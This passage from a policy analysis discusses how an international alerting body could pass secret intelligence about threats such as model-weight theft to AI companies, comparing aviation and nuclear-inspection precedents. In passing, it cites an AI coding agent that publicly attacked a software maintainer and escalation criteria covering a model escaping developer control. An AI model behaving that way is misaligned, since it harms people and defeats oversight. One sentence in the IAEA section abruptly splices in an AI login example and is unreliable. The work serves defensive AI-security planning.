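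Removing a warning was also difficult. In July, EASA replaced its broad public bulletin with a lower-level note for several Gulf states as tensions eased. About a week later, fighting resumed and EASA again advised airlines to avoid Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the Gulf of Oman (GDN Online, 2026).

The Dutch Safety Board still thinks states leave too much to airlines. It has backed UN calls to keep passenger planes out of active conflict zones, according to *Dutch Safety Board backs UN calls to keep commercial aircraft away*, a summary on the aviation news site Avi-Go. The Board also wants stricter international rules on when a state must close its own airspace.

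### How nuclear inspectors use tips

The IAEA checks whether countries are using nuclear material for weapons in breach of their agreements. Most of its information comes from the countries it inspects. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, third parties, including other states, volunteer a very small part of the total. The agency validates this third-party information, then compares it with the inspected country's declarations, IAEA inspectors' findings, satellite images and published documents. If the information doesn't match these sources, the agency asks the country to explain and may investigate further.

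These checks matter because some intelligence is false. In early 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the agency documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency compared them with genuine correspondence and found crude errors, including the signature of a minister who had left office years earlier. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council in March that the documents were not authentic.

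A tip can also lead inspectors to evidence they would otherwise have missed. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse in Tehran as a secret nuclear store. Yukiya Amano, then director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, responded that the agency did not take intelligence at face value. Inspectors took samples at the site in early 2019 and later reported particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. The samples were still useful months after the accusation because uranium particles can remain on a site for years, but an AI company warned that hackers plan to use a particular login that night would have only hours to act.

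The agency also depends on states sharing intelligence in time. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and the United States did not give the agency its intelligence on the site until the following April. By then Syria had cleared the ruins. ElBaradei criticised both the bombing and the delay. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor, but its inspectors never had a chance to see it intact. A state that is considering military action may have a strong reason to withhold intelligence from an international body.

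### Objections to hidden evidence

Iran has fought the longest dispute with the agency over evidence from unnamed sources. In 2005 American officials showed the agency documents, reportedly from a stolen laptop, that described work related to a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries and demanded to see the originals. The states that supplied the material had restricted its release, so the agency could not provide everything.

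Iran's complaint was reasonable, because a country can't easily disprove a document it has never seen, and a forger could exploit the secrecy. The agency partly agreed. In 2009 it reported that the suppliers' restrictions were making detailed discussions with Iran more difficult.

The agency mainly responded by looking for agreement between independent sources. In November 2011 it reported that it had received information from more than ten member states and added the results of its own investigations. It found the material credible overall because the technical details, people, organisations and dates were consistent. This consistency is a good reason to doubt that one government invented everything, although ten governments that share intelligence may be repeating the same original report. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated programme relevant to a nuclear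 weapon until the end of 2003.

Russia raised a broader objection between 2012 and 2014, when the agency was extending a method for judging each country's nuclear activities as a whole. Russian diplomats feared that rival governments could use secret intelligence to influence the agency's conclusions. They wanted the agency to rely on what inspectors had verified, and argued that an accused country should be able to learn where the evidence came from and answer it publicly.

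The agency replied that it assesses outside information for itself, gives the country a chance to explain inconsistencies, and remains responsible for its own conclusions. Its founding statute also invites members to supply information they think would be useful. But the agency did not promise to name its sources, and it would probably have lost many of them if it had.

The agency's answer is most persuasive when intelligence leads to something inspectors can test. Iran could question Israel's motives for naming the warehouse, but those motives did not affect the laboratory results. When inspectors find no physical evidence, the dispute is mainly about whether to trust an unnamed government, which no procedure settles.

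### Conditions that helped

European airlines and governments share a legal system. EU law requires EASA to issue advice, the Commission can approve it, and national authorities already supervise the airlines that receive it. An airline that ignores the advice may have to justify that decision to those authorities. The leading AI companies, by contrast, are mostly in the United States and China, which have no common regulator or court.

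The states in the EU's risk assessment group also trust each other enough to share some secrets. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, tried to get countries to share warnings worldwide, but this went badly. In April 2015 it opened an online repository where any member could post warnings about conflict zones, including those in other countries. Some members objected to states publishing claims about each other's airspace, and questioned how ICAO would verify them. ICAO then agreed to show each warning first to the country concerned, which had 72 hours to respond. Countries posted less and less, and in 2017 ICAO reduced the site to a list of links and then closed it.

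ICAO also argued that airlines no longer needed the repository because they could get enough information elsewhere, and an industry survey supported this. Even so, giving the country at war three days to respond would have made the repository useless in a crisis like the one in January 2020.

An airline can start avoiding a dangerous airspace within hours, reverse the decision the next week, and explain it to passengers without revealing a secret. Hundreds of airlines also receive the same advice, so a change of route reveals much less about the underlying intelligence than one AI company cancelling a login. Isolating model weights or delaying a release costs more than a detour, so an AI company may want more evidence before it agrees.

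Nuclear inspectors have legal rights of access under agreements that countries have signed, and nuclear work leaves traces that inspectors can measure, so they can test a tip without revealing its source. No treaty gives an international body similar access to AI companies, and a thief can copy model weights without leaving any physical trace.

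## How could an international AI alerting body warn companies?

An international body could warn AI companies without holding many secrets. The quickest method would probably be to send a short protective instruction, such as "replace your administrators' logins tonight", that a state has approved and the company has agreed in advance to take seriously. If the company needs details, its own government would usually have to supply them. No such body exists yet, and the proposals for one contain little about how it would use secret intelligence.

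### What governments have agreed

The closest thing to an official plan is the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that governments and companies signed on November 9, 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) describes rapid alert systems as essential and commits the signatories to early warning of serious incidents and "material precursor signals of serious harm". Those signals would include the stolen login, since the theft has not happened yet. But the signatories only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", without committing to build one. The text does not mention classified information.

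The number of signatories depends on the date. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states and ten companies. A day later the Dutch government listed nine states, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies. By November 23 President Macron of France counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

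Neither the United States nor China is on the two published lists, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are. A body that grew out of the Paris Call could therefore reach some of the most important American companies, but American intelligence agencies would not have promised to tell it anything.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). That may matter less for a warning service, because European advice to airlines isn't binding either. The more serious gap is that the declaration creates no office, so nobody is available to answer the phone at night.

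On the day Macron gave that count, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks. He wants states to develop it within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from one another. That would help companies guard against the kinds of attack their competitors have already suffered, but it wouldn't provide a way to warn them about the next attack. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to get the framework adopted.

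Governments already have one unclassified route. National computer emergency teams, which help organisations deal with cyberattacks, belong to networks such as FIRST (worldwide) and APCERT (in Asia and the Pacific). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats membership as a sign that a country can exchange information about AI risks. These teams know each other and are used to handling urgent technical messages, so a new alerting body could use their contacts.

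### Which threats deserve an international alert?

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed academic proposal. It sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. An assessor first checks that AI was a cause and that the incident is in scope. The assessor then escalates three kinds of incident immediately, without waiting for confirmation of harm: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a model's escape from its developer's control. For other incidents, the assessor considers how severe the harm is, whether it could cross borders, and whether it could be reversed.

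The researchers tried the criteria on ten documented incidents.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Chinese-linked hackers using Claude Code for espionage; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; a Russian network that planted propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
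| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India; reported Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The researchers chose the ten cases to test different parts of the framework, so five out of ten is not an estimate of how often real incidents would need escalation. They also acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of the cases differently.

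The test is more useful for showing who can detect a threat. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign because the hackers were using its model. National intelligence services, investigative journalists and media auditors found the Russian influence campaign. No AI developer's systems showed any sign of it, so pooling every developer's data would not have helped. Gomez and colleagues conclude that an escalation system needs prearranged links to institutions that look for hostile campaigns.

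They also describe a "detection asymmetry", in which only the developer can see the early signs of most kinds of AI incident but has the least incentive to report them. The stolen login is the reverse case, because only the intelligence service can see it. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* argues for escalating before harm is confirmed, because the time to intervene is short and nobody can see the whole path from the first event to the damage. That argument applies equally well to an intercepted message.

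The framework would need changes before it could handle the login, though. It assesses detected incidents, and it applies once weights have been stolen, not when someone is planning to steal them. Read literally, it might even discard the case at the first step, because human hackers with a password don't need AI. An alerting body should probably skip that step whenever an AI company is the target.

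Other researchers have focused on who would receive a warning. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a coordinator in each country, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the EU AI Office, with a shared reporting format and agreements to recognise each other's work. Groups of defenders would keep plans ready for each type of threat, including model theft. Mehta's system mainly carries reports from AI companies to governments, so it would also have to carry warnings from governments to companies. *AI Integrity* (2026) is closer to what the login would require. It recommends an American centre through which agencies would send AI developers real-time alerts about attacks in progress, but this would work only within one country.

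### Five ways to pass on a warning

None of these proposals explains how to turn one state's secret into a usable warning for a company in another state. There are at least five ways to do it. The ratings below are the author's own analysis, based on how existing secrecy rules work.

| Design | Speed | Detail for the company | Risk to sources | Reach where no security agreement exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
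| Relay sanitised alerts from states | Hours to days | Low or moderate | Low if the writer is careful | Good |
| Ask the home government to brief its cleared staff | Hours to more than a week | High | Moderate | Poor |
| Send an instruction without reasons | Perhaps two or three hours | An exact action, but no explanation | Low if many companies receive it | Good if companies trust the body |
| Give the body a cleared secretariat | Years to set up, then hours or days | Low, unless states agree to release more | High | Poor for secrets, good for unclassified alerts |
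| Ask companies to check their own records | Hours to days | High if they find something | Low if the question is broad | Good, but some governments may object |

**Relaying alerts.** A state would write an unclassified version of its report and send it to the body, whose duty officer would forward it to the company. The company would call back to check that the alert was genuine, and any engineer could then read it without a clearance. Leaving out the state's name, as Europe's airspace advice does, would help to hide the source, though hackers would still suspect the few states that are good at interception.

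AI may speed up writing the alert. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tested models on cyber threat reports and found that GLM 5.2, whose weights are public, removed sensitive details as well as leading commercial models did. An agency could run such a model on its own secure computers, without sending the report outside. But about half of the indicators GLM 5.2 listed were wrong, so someone would still have to check every draft, and approval would remain the slow part.

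**Briefing through the home government.** The body would do little more than put the government holding the secret in touch with the company's home government. It would know which official in each country can reach which AI company at any hour. The two governments would share the secret directly, so the body would never hold it. The home government could then tell the company the account name, the expected time and anything else that both governments agreed to release.

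This design is best for companies that have cleared staff and a government with close allies, but many companies have neither. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that expanding clearances, or similar vetting, could improve AI companies' defences. Following the disclosure rules of the state that holds the secret can also take days when the danger isn't imminent enough to count as an emergency.

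The body could tell a company what to do without saying why. The body and the companies would agree beforehand on a short list of protective steps, which might include replacing all administrators' logins for the servers that hold model weights and blocking large transfers from those servers. In an emergency, a state would choose a step from the list, and the body would tell the company to take it by a certain time.

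The list should contain only steps that a company can reverse and that give outsiders no access or data. It should never include installing software, opening an account for someone or sending data. An impostor who sent a false instruction could then waste a night of the company's time but couldn't get into its systems.

A single company that suddenly replaces its logins may still alert the hackers. To avoid this, the body could send the same instruction to 20 companies, or run unannounced drills across the whole industry. Both would cost money, and busy engineers will be tempted not to carry out every drill properly.

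Governments could make such instructions compulsory in their own countries. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), a version of Ortega's paper on national security incidents, proposes letting an American agency require AI providers to strengthen their security procedures after an incident. An international body is unlikely to get that power, so it would depend on companies choosing to comply.

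States could lend the body officials with clearances to form a **cleared secretariat**, which would read several countries' reports side by side. Unlike the other designs, this would let the body combine partial information from different states. One state might know that a group planned to steal a model but not whose, while another had found a stolen login without knowing who held it. With both reports, the secretariat could work out which company was in danger.

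But each state would have to trust everyone in the room. American agencies would share much less if Chinese officials were present, and vice versa. One leak could expose several countries' sources. Even after reading everything, the secretariat would still need each contributing state's consent before telling the company anything secret. This arrangement would improve the analysis, but warning the company would be about as slow as before, so it seems a poor place to start.

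The body could ask companies to search their records or devices for something specific without saying why. The companies would be free to discuss any evidence they found. For example, if hackers had stolen a contractor's login and still controlled the contractor's laptop, a request to check contractors' devices for malicious software might lead the company to the laptop before anyone accessed the model weights. A search for strange logins would not help until the hackers used the stolen login.

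This would work even better for the foreign weapons programme that uses a front business to open AI accounts. The body could ask every AI company to review new business customers who repeatedly ask about growing viruses. A company that found the accounts could suspend them without receiving any intelligence. A few days' delay would also matter less, because the programme needs months of help. Agencies that wanted a narrower search could use private set intersection.

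Companies would have to answer quickly, but current plans for the industry allow more time. Cybersecurity Dive describes a draft exchange for AI security incidents whose members would have four business days to report an incident. Complying with the request should probably also be voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) argues that false positives and early warning signs suit voluntary channels better than formal incident reports, and that broad reporting duties might discourage companies from sharing them. The forum represents AI companies, which have an interest in fewer duties. Still, most of these searches would find nothing, and a company that had to file a formal report each time would soon search less carefully.

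### Reaching Chinese companies

A warning to a Chinese company would fit into an existing emergency system that increasingly covers AI, which Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines for generative AI services, which the government updated that September, set four levels of severity and describe what companies should do before, during and after an emergency. Seventeen Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had already pledged to deal with security risks promptly.

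According to Zhang and colleagues, Chinese AI rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped.

The natural contact for a Chinese company is CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, which helped write the country's AI safety framework and has long belonged to both FIRST and APCERT. The body could pass it an unclassified alert, as it would to any other national team. Contacting the company directly might save an hour or two, but American officials should assume that the Chinese government will read anything sent to a Chinese company. Since 2021, for example, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days.

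A plain instruction, or a request to search records, is much easier to send than a briefing because neither contains a secret. Chinese companies might accept either from a body in which their own government had a say. The design also has to work for warnings from China, whose intelligence services will sometimes learn of threats to American companies. An American head of security would be just as suspicious of an instruction from Beijing.

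Deciding which governments would run the body is harder. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, proposes a system centred on the United Nations. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, among others, contributed to the report. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Each side would presumably prefer the version that gave it more influence.

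A direct line between two governments might be easier to agree on than an international body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes secure channels between senior American and Chinese officials for AI and cybersecurity. Two officials who already know each other could deal with the few worst cases faster than a body with dozens of members, but they couldn't do much for companies in other countries, such as Brazil.

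Some Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so nobody needs to steal them. Warnings about sabotage, unreleased models or dangerous customers would be more useful to these companies than warnings about theft.

### When should a company act on a warning it cannot check?

A company that receives an unexplained instruction has to decide whether the likely benefit is worth the cost. A simple rule, which is the author's analysis and not part of any proposal above, is to act when

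p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the warning is true, r is the share of the loss that acting would prevent, L is the loss if the attack succeeds, and C is the cost of acting.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a successful theft would cost the company $1 billion. Replacing all its administrators' logins and isolating the weights for a few days would cost $4 million and prevent half of the loss on average. Acting on a true warning would therefore save $500 million, so the company should act if it thinks the warning has more than a 0.8% chance of being true ($4 million ÷ $500 million).

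That is a low bar, so a company might sensibly follow an instruction that is almost certainly a false alarm. But following alerts can stop being worthwhile if they are frequent. Suppose the body sends 50 a year and each has a 0.5% chance of being true. Acting on one costs $4 million and saves $2.5 million on average. Over the year, the company spends $200 million to save $125 million, a net loss of $75 million. In about 78% of years, all 50 alerts would be false, and the engineers would notice that.

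One way the company can do better is to separate the stronger alerts from the weaker ones. Suppose 10 of the 50 alerts each have a 2.1% chance of being true and the other 40 each have a 0.1% chance, so the average is still 0.5%. Acting on only those 10 costs $40 million and saves $105 million.

The other option is to start with the cheaper step. Suppose replacing logins costs $200,000 of the $4 million and prevents 30% of the loss, while isolating the weights costs the remaining $3.8 million and prevents a further 20%. Replacing logins is then worthwhile if the chance is above about 0.07%. Isolating the weights as well is worthwhile only above 1.9%, because the extra $3.8 million prevents only that further 20%.

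| Response over one year (invented figures) | Cost | Average saving | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps for all 50 alerts | $200 million | $125 million | −$75 million |
| Both steps for the 10 stronger alerts only | $40 million | $105 million | +$65 million |
| New logins for all 50, no isolation | $10 million | $75 million | +$65 million |
| Both steps for the 10 stronger alerts, new logins for the other 40 | $48 million | $117 million | +$69 million |

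With these numbers, a company that can't tell good alerts from bad ones does almost as well by always taking the cheap step. This result depends heavily on assuming that new logins prevent 30% of the loss, and new logins would prevent much less if the hackers had already found a second way in.

The real values are hard to estimate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no record for estimating how often such warnings come true or how much a theft costs. L also depends on whose losses are counted. A company might put its own loss at $1 billion, but if the thieves used the model for cyberattacks, other people could lose many times that. If the total were $10 billion, the threshold for the full response would fall from 0.8% to 0.08%. Companies will therefore tend to ignore some warnings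 that the public would want them to follow. Governments could correct this by paying part of what companies spend responding to false alerts.

### False and self-serving warnings

States could abuse an alerting body. A government whose leading AI company is about to launch a model might send a warning to delay a foreign rival. A spy service that already has access to a company might warn it about someone else's hackers, to distract the company's security team from the service's own access. It could also send a false alarm to see how the company defends itself. Honest warnings can be wrong too, and nuclear inspectors have dealt with both forged documents and sincere mistakes.

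Confidence labels would help if they gave numbers. A company can't tell from "potentially credible", the American phrase, whether the chance is 0.5% or 50%, and the rule above requires that information. The body could ask each state to choose a range, such as below 1%, 1 to 10%, or above 10%. States would be tempted to exaggerate so that companies paid attention, and the label alone wouldn't prevent that.

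A second source makes deception harder. Suppose one state's warning has a 1% chance of being true, and a second state reports the same plot from its own sources. If the second report is ten times as likely when the plot is real as when it isn't, the chance rises to about 9%. But if the second state is only repeating what the first told it, the chance is still 1%. The body should ask both states whether their information has a common origin, though they may not want to answer.

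Waiting for a second state to confirm the warning would also be a mistake when the theft is hours away and only one intelligence service can see it. It would be better for the body to require more evidence for more expensive steps. One state's word could be enough for the body to ask a company to change its logins, but it might need two states to agree before asking for a launch delay, since that is the step a commercial rival would most like to cause.

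After each alert, a few cleared officials from other states could review the original intelligence and report only whether it supported the warning. A state could refuse to show them the intelligence, but the body could then give that state's future alerts a lower label. This penalty is mild, but it would matter to a government that wanted companies to listen.

The body should also keep a record of each state's accuracy. If a state has given 40 alerts a 10% chance of being true, about four should have been true. But a successful warning can look like a false alarm, because if the company cancels the login and the hackers give up, nothing happens. Companies can partly solve this by leaving the old account in place with no access to anything, and recording whether anyone tries to use it. An attempt from an unfamiliar computer would be good evidence that the warning was true.

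### One night, two designs

Suppose the alerting body exists and a Norwegian AI company has joined it. The company's head of security has a Norwegian clearance. At 6 p.m. in Norway, an American agency learns that a hacking group has a login for the servers that hold the company's model weights. The group took the login from a contractor's home laptop, which it still controls, and will start copying the weights at 6 a.m. All of the intelligence is American.

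| Norwegian time | The home government briefs cleared staff | The body sends an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. | The agency learns of the plan | The agency learns of the plan |
| 7 p.m. | Lawyers discuss whether the theft counts as an emergency | An official chooses "replace administrators' logins" from the agreed list |
| 8 p.m. | The lawyers are still talking | The agency confirms that the instruction reveals nothing secret and sends it with the label "above 10%" |
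| 9 p.m. | The agency approves emergency release, and the body supplies the number of the duty officer in Oslo | The body calls the company and, as cover, sends 19 others the same instruction |
| 10 p.m. | Oslo receives the report and finds the head of security | Engineers are replacing 300 logins, and some automatic backups fail |
| 11 p.m. | The head of security travels to a government office | The stolen login no longer works |
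| Midnight | The head of security hears about the account and the laptop, and what they may tell colleagues | The engineers go home |
| 1 a.m. | The company disables the account and takes the laptop offline | Nothing further happens |
| 6 a.m. | The group's login fails | The group's login fails |
| 9 a.m. | Investigators are examining the laptop | The contractor types a new password into the infected laptop, and the group has a working login again |

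The instruction stopped the login two hours sooner than the briefing did, which made no difference that night. If the group had planned to start at midnight, only the instruction would have been in time. The briefing was slower, but because it dealt with the laptop, it alone still protected the company the next morning.

The alerting body could send both the instruction and the briefing. It would send the instruction at 8 p.m. and keep working on the briefing, so the company would already have closed the most urgent gap when the briefing arrived. If the body couldn't get permission for the briefing, it could ask the company at midnight to check every contractor's device. A standard instruction that also blocked administrators from using personal computers for a week would help too, and would reveal nothing about the source.

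The cover would cost about $4 million if each of the 20 companies spent $200,000 on new logins. Using the earlier invented figures, a 10% chance of preventing 30% of a $1 billion loss is worth $30 million, so the cover would still be worthwhile. The 19 companies that weren't in danger might disagree, unless they expected the same protection if they were threatened later.

If the company were Chinese, the briefing would probably not happen, because American officials would be unlikely to send Beijing a secret report within hours. The instruction could still arrive at 9 p.m. if an official in Washington was willing to send it and the company had already decided to follow it.
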